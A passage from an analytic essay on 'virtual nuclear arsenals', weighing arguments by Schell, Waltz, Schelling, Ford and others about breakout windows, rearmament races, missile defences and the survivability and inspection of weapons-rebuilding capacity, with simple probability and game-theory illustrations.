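Ford describes measures short of rebuilding as a buffer that would keep states from activating their nuclear plans too hastily. How well that buffer works depends on the violator. The RAND writers could imagine other countries using conventional force against a new arsenal in "a state like North Korea", but hardly in China or Russia. Against a major power, the agreement would depend heavily on rebuilding, and a president would also find a major power the most frightening violator to accuse.

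### Whether factories can deter

Waltz attacked the theory itself in *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1997). Playing on Schell's slogan, he wrote that "factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods" (quoted by Ford). He thought only actual weapons could deter, and that relying on the factory is "deterrence one step removed".

He is right about the window. Until the responder has built a weapon, it can't threaten nuclear retaliation, and having a factory doesn't shorten those weeks. But Schell's claim was that a government would not start building if it expected to end up facing another arsenal. Ordinary deterrence also depends on expected consequences. A shopkeeper, for example, may decide not to cut prices because the shop opposite could cut its own next week.

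Waltz's "one step" is several, and this is the stronger part of his objection. A government facing a finished arsenal has to judge whether its rival would use it. If the arsenal is virtual, the government also has to judge whether the rival would notice the breach, agree to respond and succeed in building weapons. If it thinks each of these four steps is 90 per cent likely, and they are independent, it will put the whole sequence at about 66 per cent. A reckless leader, or one with optimistic advisers, could talk himself into a much lower figure. The argument requires the violator to foresee the response, and each additional step makes it easier for the violator to believe that the response will fail.

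Before the others caught up, the violator might threaten its neighbours or bomb the factories they were trying to restart. Waltz worried about a quick seizure of territory, which Cold War strategists called the "Hamburg grab". An aggressor takes a city before its opponents can mobilise and then stops. By the time they have rebuilt their weapons, their only nuclear remedy is a war that would do far more harm than losing the city. Some experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they feared attacks planned to finish before the victim's weapons were ready.

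Thirty days is ample time to occupy a city, and a shorter window might be enough. Matching the violator's arsenal afterward doesn't return the territory. As Ford notes, the scenario shows a general weakness of nuclear deterrence against small-scale aggression, and strategists devised it when both sides already had large arsenals.

Pifer argues that conventional forces can deter such an attack by denying the aggressor its gains. He thinks American forces could defeat the attack directly in most scenarios. This is a fair answer to a conventional land grab in a disarmed world, but it is less reassuring if the aggressor has already built nuclear weapons, because the defending side would have none. The capacity to rebuild can discourage a state from seeking a permanent nuclear advantage, but holding Hamburg would still require troops.

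### States that want the bomb for other reasons

The argument also assumes that the violator wants to get ahead of the states that would respond. Ford thinks there may be "a basic incoherence" in this argument. In Schell's mechanism, nuclear weapons are useful only against other nuclear weapons, so a state won't build them if its rivals would then build their own. But if that were their only use, no state in a disarmed world would want them, and there would be no breakout to deter.

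Calling the argument incoherent goes a little too far, because a government might want to be the only one with the bomb so that it could bully countries without one, and it would lose that ability when they rebuilt. But the argument does fail for governments with other aims. The 1993 RAND study accepted that virtual abolition required states not to rely on nuclear weapons for anything except deterring nuclear attack on their homelands.

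Let G be what the violator gains during the window and L how much worse off it is afterwards, with its rivals rearmed, than if it had kept to the agreement. The threat to rebuild deters it only if

G < L

For a would-be bully, L is probably positive, because it has exchanged a disarmed world for a dangerous stand-off. L may be negative for a country that fears invasion by a much stronger neighbour, because its few weapons would still deter the invasion after the neighbour had rebuilt, leaving it better off than before. Since G can't be less than zero, no window, even one of a few hours, is short enough to deter this country from breaking the agreement.

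Countries that want nuclear weapons for prestige are similar, since the weapons would still bring some prestige, though less, if other countries had them too. Countries that want them to deter chemical or biological attack are also similar.

The United States is the obvious example of the stronger neighbour, even for distant countries. Waltz pointed out that President George W. Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil" in 2002 and then invaded Iraq. Iran and North Korea had to think that they might be next. Waltz argued that no country could build a conventional defence against the United States, so only nuclear weapons could dissuade it.

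Pifer uses the same imbalance to recommend disarmament to Americans. He compares US defence spending of 640 billion dollars a year with estimates of 188 billion for China and 88 billion for Russia, and concludes that the United States could protect itself with conventional forces alone. He may well be right, but governments in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang would see those figures as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. A US threat to rebuild its own would hardly deter them from cheating, because they would be cheating to protect themselves from the US air force.

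In defense of the idea, Ford replies that a policy can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every breakout. That is reasonable, since an agreement would have some value if it stopped states that want weapons to bully others, even if it didn't stop states that want them out of fear. But he also thinks that relying on reconstitution could make some states more likely to break out. A state that fears a quick conventional attack can't wait weeks for its weapons, so under a virtual arsenal it has a reason to build them early. Ford leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh this instability. The answer depends on how many of the states that might cheat are motivated by fear and how many want to bully others.

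### Protecting allies

The United States has long promised to defend allies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. Many of them could build their own nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. If American protection became less credible, some might reconsider.

Waltz thought a virtual arsenal would be useless for protecting allies. People had doubted America's promise to defend its allies even when it had many thousands of warheads. He considered deterrence by mere capacity shaky even when a state was protecting its own territory, and wrote that it would "find no credit abroad". The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz disagreed. According to Ford, they suggested that countries unable to rebuild could ally with former nuclear powers that still could, and called this arrangement "plausible and effective".

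The two sides seem to have different threats in mind. In Drell and Jeanloz's account, allies would have some assurance that a country that broke out could not remain the only nuclear power for long. Ideally, a country would consider this before cheating. But an ally facing a ground invasion next week would most want help during the weeks before the weapons were rebuilt.

Ford adds that restarting production for an ally's sake would be a drastic step. If an American president did so over a regional dispute, several other countries, including some with no interest in the dispute, would probably begin crash programmes to build nuclear weapons. Today a president can at least send a submarine or a bomber without creating new nuclear powers. The ally would know this, and might look more seriously at building its own weapons.

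In the Hoover Institution's book, Pifer suggests getting round the disagreement by relying on conventional forces. Cold War allies used to ask whether an American president would "risk Chicago for Bonn", then the West German capital, and he admits that doubts always lingered. In a world without nuclear weapons, defending Bonn would no longer put Chicago at risk of nuclear attack, so an American promise to defend it should be more believable. He pointed out in 2015 that NATO's European members had a combined economy seven times the size of Russia's. Four of the five American allies he lists in the western Pacific are island nations, which makes them harder to invade. He conceded that Russia could assemble superior conventional forces in some places, such as opposite the Baltic states.

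This is more persuasive than a promise based on factories. But it fails if someone cheats, and Pifer would keep some capacity to rebuild as a hedge against that. Until the United States had rebuilt its weapons, the violator could threaten Chicago again, and the president could not make a nuclear threat in return. American protection would be weakest just when an ally next door to the violator had become a nuclear target.

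### Missile defences

Missile defences affect the window by changing what it takes to have a usable weapon. If the responders can shoot down the violator's first few missiles, the violator must build more before it can threaten anyone, which adds b days to its breakout time. If the violator has defences too, the responders need r extra days to build enough missiles to get through. The window becomes

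W = D + C + (R + r) − (B + b)

In the first example, W was 30 days. If the responders' defences delay the violator by 20 days, W falls to 10. If only the violator has defences and they delay the responders by 20 days, W rises to 50. If both sides are delayed equally, W stays at 30. Ford (2010) makes the same point less mathematically in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, arguing that defences are stabilising when the victim has them but may be destabilising when the violator does.

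Schell was optimistic about defences. In *The Abolition* he imagined a violator with a small, untested force, built in secret, facing a large defensive system that its opponents had tested and deployed openly. This was an answer to hidden weapons, the case that gives a violator the longest window. Keith Payne, an American strategist who has long supported missile defence, agreed that defences would reduce what a violator could gain before others rebuilt, and added that they could also protect the factories needed for rebuilding. Speaking for the Bush administration in 2007, Ford argued that even defences a violator could eventually overcome would give more time to other countries, which had been painfully slow to respond to Iran and North Korea.

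Michael Brown, an American political scientist, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the forces states could rebuild quickly would be small, so a violator with good defences might be able to ignore them. He thought an agreement might therefore have to ban missile defences altogether.

Harald Müller proposed a compromise in which countries could keep missile defences, provided that none had enough to stop the combined missiles of everyone likely to respond. Suppose a violator can intercept 30 missiles and each responder can finish one a day. One country acting alone would need 30 days to build that many, while three together would need 10. The compromise makes r much smaller without leaving anyone undefended, but Ford observes that it deters a violator only if the violator expects the others to rebuild and combine their forces. The reluctant governments Kay describes would have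 to make that decision jointly as well as quickly.

Defences also make the reserve more expensive. If its planners expect a violator to have some, they have to maintain enough production capacity to overwhelm them, which requires larger factories than a few dozen warheads would need. Payne himself admitted that uneven defences could make an agreement based on virtual arsenals much harder to reach. No missile defence would stop a warhead that arrived in a van or a small boat, the delivery methods Waltz mentioned. A violator with only a handful of hidden weapons would have strong reason to use those methods against the sort of defensive system Schell described.

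## The argument that it would start a race to rearm

Schelling expected the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons to make governments rush to rearm, whereas Schell expected it to hold them back. In Schelling's argument, the race can start between two governments that have both kept the agreement, once they begin to think that war is coming.

### A nervous world

Schelling first wrote about deterrence after total disarmament in Foreign Affairs in 1962. His premise, which Waltz quotes, was that only "universal brain surgery" could make people forget weapons and how to build them. Schelling returned to the subject in 2009 because politicians and scholars were again seriously discussing abolition, and he had come across nobody who asked what would happen in a major war. He wrote that people might hope a world without nuclear weapons would have no major wars, "but it always did".

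When war breaks out or looks likely, every responsible government has to expect the others to start rebuilding their nuclear weapons. It can't safely wait for proof, because a rival with a few weeks' start might finish first. So it starts too, perhaps in secret or openly as a warning. The others notice or guess, which confirms their fears. The result is a reconstitution race, even if none of these states wanted nuclear weapons a month earlier.

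Schelling then asked what the winner would do. It might use its first few weapons on the enemy's factories and laboratories, go on building more, and demand surrender. It might threaten to attack unless the enemy stopped work and let in inspectors, or saboteurs, to search for its scientists and hidden material, or it might strike at the enemy's leaders. He remarked that every one of these acts would be in the interest of self-defence. Even a promise to match any rearmament, which Schell relied on, could mean hurrying to build one weapon and dropping it on the rival's plants.

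Governments would prepare for this in peacetime by drawing up and practising plans to start rebuilding at once, and by keeping lists of foreign nuclear sites to attack. Their intelligence agencies would make finding those sites their highest priority. Schelling wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war".

Schelling's own article gives some reason to doubt the last step, in which the winner coerces or strikes. He counted some eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and didn't use them, including American wars in Korea and Vietnam and Britain's war with Argentina. The parallel is loose, though, because most of these enemies were nowhere near building a bomb, and few threatened the nuclear power's survival. The United States between 1945 and 1949 is a closer parallel, since it alone had the bomb and knew that the Soviet Union would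 want one, yet it didn't attack. According to *Thinking the Unthinkable … Again*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, some in Washington still talked in the early 1950s of destroying the Soviet arsenal before it could develop, but such talk disappeared once the Soviet Union had enough weapons to make a first strike futile.

Herman Kahn described the same temptation in 1960. Ford quotes his warning that if a disarmament agreement broke down and one side had a lead, it might feel compelled to perform "a great public service" by ending the arms race before a balance of terror returned. The most reliable way to do that would be to stop its opponent from rearming. This is a problem for Schell because the others' ability to rearm, which is meant to make a temporary lead worthless, also gives the leader a reason to act before they catch up.

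Kahn expected hidden stocks and thought they would make matters worse. He considered a disarmed world "hopelessly unstable" without a reliable way to cope with them. A government that suspects a hidden stock may believe it has already lost the race when its rival is only starting, which gives it a reason to start rearming early and to hide a stock of its own.

Waltz wrote in 1997 that countries with virtual arsenals would "worry incessantly" about falling behind in their ability to produce and deploy weapons quickly. He also thought the temptation to move first, which second-strike forces had removed, would return. In his later article, he predicted "a mad scramble to rearm" as soon as a state believed its existence was threatened.

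### The comparison with 1914

Critics of virtual arsenals often cite the summer of 1914. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Under the Schlieffen Plan, its army would defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia had finished assembling its larger forces. In Ford's summary of the critics' case, Germany would lose its advantage if it waited, so one power's decision to mobilize was in effect a decision for total war. Schelling had used the same example in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a passage reproduced by Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), he described railways and army reserves as machinery that was hard and dangerous to stop once it was moving.

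A race to rebuild warheads would work in much the same way. The state that prepares faster gains a temporary lead, and its rivals can't tell whether it is taking a precaution or starting an attack.

Historians, however, have come to doubt this account of 1914. Gavin (2026) writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that most of them now think the war resulted from a deliberate political process and not from mobilization schedules alone. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argued that Schelling and other strategists drew the wrong lessons from the crisis and should have asked what governments ought to have done politically, both during the crisis and in the years before it. Gavin also questions whether arms races cause wars. The naval race between Britain and France was the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century and led to nothing close to war, though he grants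 that scholars haven't reached a consensus on the question.

If the historians are right, 1914 is decent evidence that timetables influence governments already willing to fight, but poor evidence that timetables can force governments into a war none of them wants. Some German leaders preferred war in 1914 to war a few years later because they expected Russia's army to be much stronger by then. They made a political decision based on an advantage they expected to lose, and Kahn thought a preventive war would start the same way.

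The comparison is also weaker because mobilizing meant attacking for Germany, whose plan sent troops into Belgium almost at once, while a state that rebuilds a warhead can keep it in storage. There would probably be more time to talk as well. Only two days passed between Russia's order for general mobilization and Germany's declaration of war, whereas Schell's agreement would leave six or eight weeks before the first weapons were ready. Under Mazarr's scheme, which allows for rebuilding in days, the timetable could be much closer to that of 1914.

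### A two-state game

The race argument depends on how much a state gains by rebuilding alone. Suppose two states must each choose either to rebuild or to hold, which means leaving the reserve untouched, and neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same. They are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| This state's choice | The other holds | The other rebuilds |
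|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Rebuild | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Take the case where a lone rebuilder gets 3. It enjoys a brief lead, but the others then rearm and it would have done better to leave things alone. Let p be the probability that the other state holds. Holding is then worth 4p on average, and rebuilding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding is better when

4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3

A state therefore does better by holding only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold too. If both states are that confident, they hold and get 4 each, but if neither is, they rebuild and get only 2 each. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and treats the chances as even, expects 2 from holding and 2.5 from rebuilding, so it rebuilds. This is close to Schelling's nervous world, since neither state is trying to get ahead.

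If a state that rebuilds alone gets 5, trust doesn't help, because rebuilding is the better choice whatever the other state does. It brings 5 instead of 4 if the other state holds, and 2 instead of 0 if the other state rebuilds. Both states therefore rebuild and get 2 each.

More generally, if a lone rebuilder gets g, and g is less than 4, holding is best when

p > 2/(6 − g)

At g = 2 a state needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will keep to the agreement, and at g = 1 more than 40 per cent. Anything that makes a lone lead less useful, such as quick inspection or strong conventional forces, lets an agreement hold with less trust.

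A crisis can change whether a state should hold, even if g stays the same. Suppose war now looks likely, and being caught without weapons would be a disaster worth −4 instead of a setback worth 0. With g at 3, a state should hold only if it is more than 6/7, or about 86 per cent, sure that its rival will too. The crisis will probably also have made it less sure. An agreement that had worked for twenty years could therefore fail within a week, even if no state's factories had changed.

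### Faster reserves and less time to talk

Supporters of weaponless deterrence can try to reduce g by making reserves quick to activate. If the others could match a violator almost immediately, its lead might be worth so little that g fell from 3 to 1, and 40 per cent confidence would be enough. But the violator may have a fast reserve as well, which would leave diplomats less time to stop the race. The following figures assume, as in the earlier examples, that the other side needs 20 days to notice a secret start and 10 more to decide.

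| Time to rebuild | Who starts | From detection to the first weapon | Violator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days for both | Either | 40 days | 30 days |
| 30 days for X, 60 for Y | Y | 40 days | None |
| 30 days for X, 60 for Y | X | 10 days | 60 days |
| 30 days for both | Either | 10 days | 30 days |

If both sides speed up, the lead is no shorter than when both were slow, and diplomats have 10 days instead of 40. The responding government would reach its decision on the day the violator finished its first weapon.

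Hidden weapons are still the exception. Fast reserves shorten the lead of a violator that has hidden weapons, and they don't reduce the time for diplomacy, because there was none before the weapons appeared. But governments that choose fast reserves for this reason will have to accept very short crises whenever someone starts to rearm in secret.

### Unequal speeds

Ford reports that Mazarr considered unequal reaction times "perhaps the most serious challenge" for virtual arsenals. Suppose that in the game X is much faster than Y, so X would get 5 from rebuilding alone, while Y would get only 1 from doing so. X then does best by rebuilding, whatever Y does. Y would hold if it were at least 40 per cent sure that X would hold too, but it can see X's incentive to rebuild, so it rebuilds as well and gets 2 instead of 0. One fast state is therefore enough to start the race, even if the other doesn't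 want to get ahead.

States would differ in how quickly they could rebuild. Technicians can reassemble some old warhead designs quickly and others only with difficulty, and a finished warhead still needs a missile or aircraft, a trained crew and working communications. Ford finds it hard to imagine how a treaty could set common rebuilding times, because states keep their warhead designs secret and start with different equipment and budgets. A treaty might also have to cover conventional missiles accurate enough to hit nuclear sites, since a state could use them to slow its rival's rebuilding. Each state would have an incentive to cheat on any limit the treaty set on rebuilding speed.

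He expects a "racing race", a competition to find faster ways of rearming. Governments could design warheads for quick assembly, or make components in advance and store them separately. Kahn had given an example from tank production. The best turret for the American M-60 was cast in one piece, which only a few foundries could do. A turret made in several pieces would be slightly worse, but almost any foundry could help produce it, so a country preparing to mobilize should choose that design. Kahn also noted that competition in research can be tense, because a single experiment may give one side a lead.

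Such a contest is presumably less dangerous day to day than one in finished missiles, but it makes the next crisis shorter, and poorer countries might cut corners on safety to keep up. Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, warned that crews without recent practice would make more errors as they returned weapons to high alert. In 2007 the US Air Force unknowingly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country. Its investigators traced the mistake to declining attention to nuclear work since the end of the Cold War. The flight took place in peacetime, in a force that had never disarmed. Regular drills would keep people in practice, but Ford points out that a drill held during a tense period could look like actual rearmament and set off the race.

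### Wildfire

The race described so far is between two countries. Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, worried about what he called "wildfire" proliferation. In Ford's account, countries that saw others adopting deliberate reserves would improve their own preparations, which would give their neighbours reason to do the same. Countries whose capacity was a by-product of civil industry would gradually begin to maintain it deliberately, and more countries would be able to join a race at short notice.

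More participants make holding harder even if each is quite trustworthy. There are nine nuclear-armed states today. Suppose that each is 95 per cent sure that any one of the others will hold, and that a single state rebuilding would be enough to leave it behind. Its confidence that all eight will hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, which is just below the two-thirds it needs when a lone rebuilder gets 3. With forty states, roughly the number that experts considered technically capable in 1997, the figure falls to about 14 per cent. (This treats the decisions as independent and every other state as an equal threat. Real governments worry about only a few rivals, but they also copy each other.)

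Schell thought the nuclear balance at zero would probably be less complicated than the Cold War balance. Ford finds this unlikely, because each state would have to guard against many possible opponents, alone and in combination, rebuilding at different speeds.

The historical record is more reassuring than the arithmetic. As Waltz recalled in *Waltz Responds*, President John F. Kennedy speculated in 1963 that ten countries would be able to deploy nuclear weapons by 1970 and fifteen to twenty by 1975. The actual number peaked at ten, when some successor states of the Soviet Union inherited weapons, and later settled at nine. Waltz thought this was because most countries feel secure enough without them. But some of those countries, such as Germany and Japan, feel secure partly because an ally has nuclear weapons, and that protection would be weaker in a disarmed world. The record shows that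 governments don't build the bomb merely because they can, but it is less useful for predicting what they would do after their protectors had disarmed.

### Replies to the race argument

Mazarr replied that states in a reconstitution race were "highly unlikely" to adopt doctrines that called for launching weapons as crews reassembled them. If so, a race might end in a stand-off rather than war. Ford can't see what this confidence rests on. Unless the slower state's capacity could survive any attack, the faster one would have a powerful incentive to strike, whatever its doctrine. He adds that people who want to take missiles off alert generally don't trust doctrine either. They argue that a state with reason to launch on warning would probably do so despite its official policy. Mazarr's reply also leaves out coercion, since the state that finishes first could, without launching anything, demand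 that its rival stop work.

Blair expected a race to rearm to become more stable as it went on. States would gradually raise the readiness of some forces. Those forces, along with inactive weapons that an enemy couldn't destroy, would provide "ballast" for the later stages. Further preparations might not alarm anyone. He noted that the Soviet Union apparently raised its nuclear alert levels many times during Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing.

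Ford calls this "a rather astonishing concession". If weapons on alert make a crisis steadier, he asks, why take them off alert or abolish them? That is a fair question for Blair, who favoured doing both, though someone could consistently believe that a few weapons would steady a crisis and that abolition would make crises rarer. The larger difficulty is that the race is most dangerous after one side has built its first weapon and before the other has, when there is not yet any steadying effect. Blair's Soviet example also counts against him, because intelligence services that missed changes in a large arsenal might miss the start of a rebuilding programme.

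Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling exaggerated what a handful of nuclear weapons could achieve. They are good at destroying cities, but, following the writer Ward Wilson, he held that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. He argued that governments that agreed to disarm would already have accepted this view of nuclear weapons and would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. They would have less reason to rebuild in a crisis or to panic if a rival did.

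In the game, this is a claim that g is small, and perhaps below 2, in which case a state would hold even if it thought its rival as likely to rebuild as to hold. It is a better answer to Schelling than Mazarr's because it removes the prize for rearming first. But a few weapons could destroy a few laboratories and assembly plants, and the winner of Schelling's race might use them for that instead of trying to defeat an army. The lesson about cities is also disputed, since historians still argue over how much the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki contributed to Japan's surrender. And even if the leaders who disarm accept the lesson, their successors may not. Schelling wondered whether a political party could campaign for abandoning the treaty, and how other countries would react.

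Bollfrass also argued that the United States and Russia would never disarm without first reaching a stable political settlement, and that the settlement would prevent the panic Schelling feared. Ford describes the same point as a sort of "Catch-22", because a world that could agree to virtual arsenals might no longer need them. Mazarr disagreed, saying that states could accept virtual arsenals while regarding each other much as they did just after the Cold War. If he was right, the agreement is easier to reach but has to survive ordinary rivalry, so a race is more likely. In either case, settlements can break down, as relations between Russia and the West have since 2009.

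Schelling and Waltz also have limited evidence. Both rely on the long peace between nuclear powers, but there has been only one Cold War, and nobody can tell from it how much of that peace was due to deterrence and how much to luck. There is also no experience of a disarmed world to compare it with. Schelling cites the crises over Berlin and Cuba as ones that the superpowers got through, but he judges the disarmed world by how its crises might go wrong. A fair comparison would consider failure in both. A race from zero might end with the use of a few weapons, which would be terrible, but a failure of deterrence today would begin with thousands, so the race could be the smaller danger even if it were more likely.

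Acton asks in what circumstances states would have minimal incentives to rearm merely because they feared that an adversary might. The game suggests that a lone lead must be worth less than continued restraint, even in a crisis. It also suggests that the main rivals should be able to rebuild at similar speeds, and that inspectors should be able to show that nobody has started. These conditions are possible between two states that have negotiated with each other for decades, but they would be much harder to arrange among nine.

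### Rearming by agreement

Schelling suggested, without much confidence, that when a race looked imminent, all sides might instead agree to a crash programme of rearmament. Each would build a "minimum deterrent" arsenal under the same inspections that had verified disarmament. Inspectors would already know the sites and have access to them, so they could check that nobody was building faster or more than agreed.

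Suppose that a controlled rebuilding is worth 3 to each state, since both end up armed but neither has had to fear a first strike while rebuilding. That is less than the 4 each gets if both hold, but more than the 2 each gets from a race. A government that no longer trusted its rival to hold could propose a controlled rebuilding instead of starting to rearm in secret. But the faster state may refuse if it expects to win a race and get 5. Negotiators would also have to settle numbers and schedules within days, during the worst crisis in decades.

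They could write the schedule into the original treaty, so governments would only have to activate it. That would save time but weaken deterrence. A state that wanted nuclear weapons for prestige, or for protection against a stronger neighbour's army, could provoke a crisis and would then get them with international approval. The arrangement suits states that fear a race more than they want the weapons, but the treaty would need a harsher response to other states.

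Despite these objections, Ford thought it premature to dismiss deliberate reserves. He argued that since incidental capacity would remain anyway, some deliberate capacity might be the "least worst" option for the former nuclear powers. He also warned against comparing reserves with an imagined world of deep peace, since today's arsenals have their own instabilities and may not stay as they are. This is a reasonable case for keeping a reserve once the weapons have gone, but a weaker one for giving them up, because states with missile submarines at sea have much less reason to hurry in a crisis.

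## Protecting, inspecting and maintaining the capacity to rebuild

A missile submarine on patrol is hard to disable, because an attacker has to find and destroy the submarine or its missiles. If its owner joins an abolition agreement, the warheads might be stored in pieces in one depot and the missiles in another, with the submarine mothballed at a pier. To have a usable weapon again, the country must reassemble the warheads, return the missiles to service, mount the warheads on them, load the submarine and get it out to sea. As Ford points out, an attacker can stop this process at any step, and wrecking the dock might be enough.

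### Every necessary site has to survive

A deployed force can lose most of its weapons and still retaliate. If four submarines are at sea and each has only an even chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. With a dismantled arsenal, the country needs every link in the chain. Suppose it depends on eight sites, such as depots, assembly plants and ports, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that all eight survive is

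0.9⁸ ≈ 43 per cent

Each site is much safer than one of the submarines, but the country would probably be unable to rebuild. Without spares, each site would need a 98.7 per cent chance of survival for the whole chain to have a 90 per cent chance.

If the country duplicates every site, it loses a step only when an attack destroys both copies, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chance that every step is still possible is then

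0.99⁸ ≈ 92 per cent

Both results assume that the sites fail independently. If a single leaked plan or shared weakness would make both copies of a site fail, the duplicates add nothing and the figure falls back to 43 per cent. But if all the sites survived or failed together, the figure would be 90 per cent even without duplicates.

An attacker will also look for the weakest site to target. If it can cut that site's chance of survival to 50 per cent, the single chain survives 24 per cent of the time. With duplicate sites, the chain survives 70 per cent of the time if both copies of the weak site have a 50 per cent chance.

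The United States has been reducing duplication among its nuclear weapons sites. It had 15 in 1980 and eight by 2005, and Ford wrote in 2010 that it planned to keep four to six. Weapons engineers told him that even a simple conventional attack on the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads, would immediately cripple the whole complex. Britain and France, Ford noted in 2011, each concentrated their weapons work in a single facility. All three countries could consolidate because they had finished weapons to rely on. Restoring duplicate sites would be expensive. According to one American estimate, building a separate plant for warhead cores, instead of fitting it into the existing laboratory at Los Alamos, would have added 180 million dollars in construction costs alone, at 1995 prices.

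### Going underground

Drell and Jeanloz argued that a country could protect its virtual arsenal by hardening the facilities, burying them deeply and spreading them out. They thought tunnelling technology was good enough and widely available enough to make this feasible, and that these measures would greatly reduce the chance of a successful first strike.

Many governments already build military sites underground. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, they do so because conventional bombs can now destroy almost any fixed surface target that an attacker can identify, and because digging into rock is often cheaper than pouring ever thicker concrete. In the early 2000s the US government counted more than 70 countries with underground military facilities, according to the Arms Control Association. The ones that most worried American planners were about 1,000 feet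 down, with concrete that could withstand up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure.

Ford replies that the country must also be able to get the finished warheads out of the protected factory, put them on missiles or aircraft, and command them. If it can't, productive capacity that survives an attack may remain "entombed". Suppose the country in the example buries five of its eight sites so deeply that nothing can destroy them, but leaves a port, an airfield and a communications centre on the surface, each with a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Its chance of being able to rebuild rises from 43 per cent to 73 per cent. Digging deeper at the five sites can't raise it further.

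He doesn't rule out a survivable system, but he thinks it would mean recreating almost the entire weapons complex in a new form, with large and sustained spending. Few countries could afford that, which he sees as a possible benefit because it would limit how many could join a race to rearm. But deep bunkers would give rivals a reason to plan for ground-penetrating nuclear weapons, so protecting one country's reserve could lead another to make its own more elaborate.

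### What inspectors learn, attackers can use

The Arms Control Association adds that an attacker must know exactly where a deeply buried target is to destroy it. Inspectors would need the same information, because an abolition agreement would work only if they could visit the depots and plants, count what was there and confirm that nobody had started assembling it. Every party would then learn from their reports which few places to hit. Even Mazarr admitted that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly", and he wasn't sure that anyone could resolve the conflict.

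Keeping duplicate sites secret makes them safer from attack, but an inspector who comes across one can't tell whether it is a legitimate spare or part of a secret weapons programme. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, studied ways of verifying disarmament and acknowledged that no system could give absolute assurance that a former nuclear power hadn't hidden a few weapons. Letting countries hide their reserves would greatly increase that uncertainty. Ford describes the likely result as a vicious cycle, in which governments that can't be sure about each other demand larger reserves as insurance, and the larger reserves are harder to inspect.

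A country can partly resolve the conflict between inspection and protection for things it can move. It could declare twenty vaults, keep components in four, let inspectors open any vaults they chose, and shuffle the contents after they left. Inspectors could check the total over time, while an attacker able to destroy five vaults would, on average, hit only one that held components. An assembly plant or a submarine dock can't be shuffled, so the conflict is easier to manage for Mazarr's stored components than for the factories in Schell's scheme.

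### How large a reserve

A government also has to decide what it would rebuild. A few crude weapons might be enough to threaten a violator's cities, but destroying the violator's half-built arsenal would require accuracy, which complicates warhead design. A missile's re-entry vehicle flies more steadily when the heavy part sits near the nose, which requires a very small warhead, and small warheads are hard to build. In 2010 Ford found almost no sign that anyone had seriously studied these requirements for a world without nuclear weapons.

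American production figures show how much the choice matters. At that time the United States planned for Los Alamos to be able to make 20 to 80 warhead cores, or pits, a year. Even at 80 a year, it would make only about a dozen in the eight weeks in which Schell hoped to have 200 warheads on cruise missiles. Making pits for all 200 would take two and a half years, and making them for the 2,000 warheads at the top of RAND's range would take 25 years.

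A country could meet the faster schedules only by building a much larger plant or by making pits in advance and storing them. In *The US nuclear weapon infrastructure and a stable global nuclear weapons regime* (2009), John Immele and Richard Wagner (who had also co-written the 1990 paper on virtual deployment) were uneasy about both options. They wanted countries to balance their readiness to produce weapons against restraint and openness, so that political tension wouldn't set off a production race. They judged the modest pit production then planned to be broadly consistent with that balance, but they considered large stocks of finished components, and the capacity to turn them back into weapons, a potential source of instability. This is a serious problem for Schell and Mazarr, whose timetables depend on such stocks.

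Production lines don't expand easily, which is a problem for keeping a small plant and enlarging it when necessary, as their objection might suggest. In the 1990s the United States moved the manufacture of neutron generators, which supply the neutrons that start a warhead's chain reaction, from Florida to Sandia National Laboratory in New Mexico. The old plant could make up to 6,900 a year when last operating. Sandia planned for about 1,000 and designed a line where engineers and production staff worked side by side. Midway through the move, officials decided that Sandia should also be able to supply warheads in storage, in case the country needed them again. Sandia had to separate the two groups again, and its capacity still reached only about 1,500. Its review advised planners to assume they would need capacity near the high end of the estimates. Ford adds that 1,500 might be plenty for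 rebuilding from zero, so the example mainly shows how hard it is to change the size of a plant.

A smaller arsenal also doesn't save much money. After President George H. W. Bush's arms cuts of 1991, weapons production fell by about half, but the size and cost of the complex barely changed, because most of the expense is fixed. A country that had given up its last warhead would still have to pay for most of the buildings and staff.

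### Forgetting how

Schell relied on the fact that nobody can uninvent the bomb, but the American experience suggests that people can forget how to make a particular bomb surprisingly quickly.

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989 because of environmental contamination, while it was still making pits for the W-88 warhead carried on Trident missiles. The United States later needed a few more, and Los Alamos had to learn the process again under stricter safety rules. It delivered its first pit in 2003, but the pit did not pass its quality review until 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed. One difficulty was that Los Alamos cast the metal while Rocky Flats had worked it into shape, which made the new pits perform slightly differently. Scientists had to show without a nuclear test that the difference was acceptable.

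A secret material called Fogbank caused similar trouble. It was part of the W-76 warhead, which the government planned to start refurbishing in 2007, but the weapons complex had kept few records of how to make it and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Workers designed a new process, but the material it produced didn't match the original. After they made an acceptable version in 2008, they discovered that the original process had accidentally introduced an impurity that improved the material and was missing from their earlier attempt.

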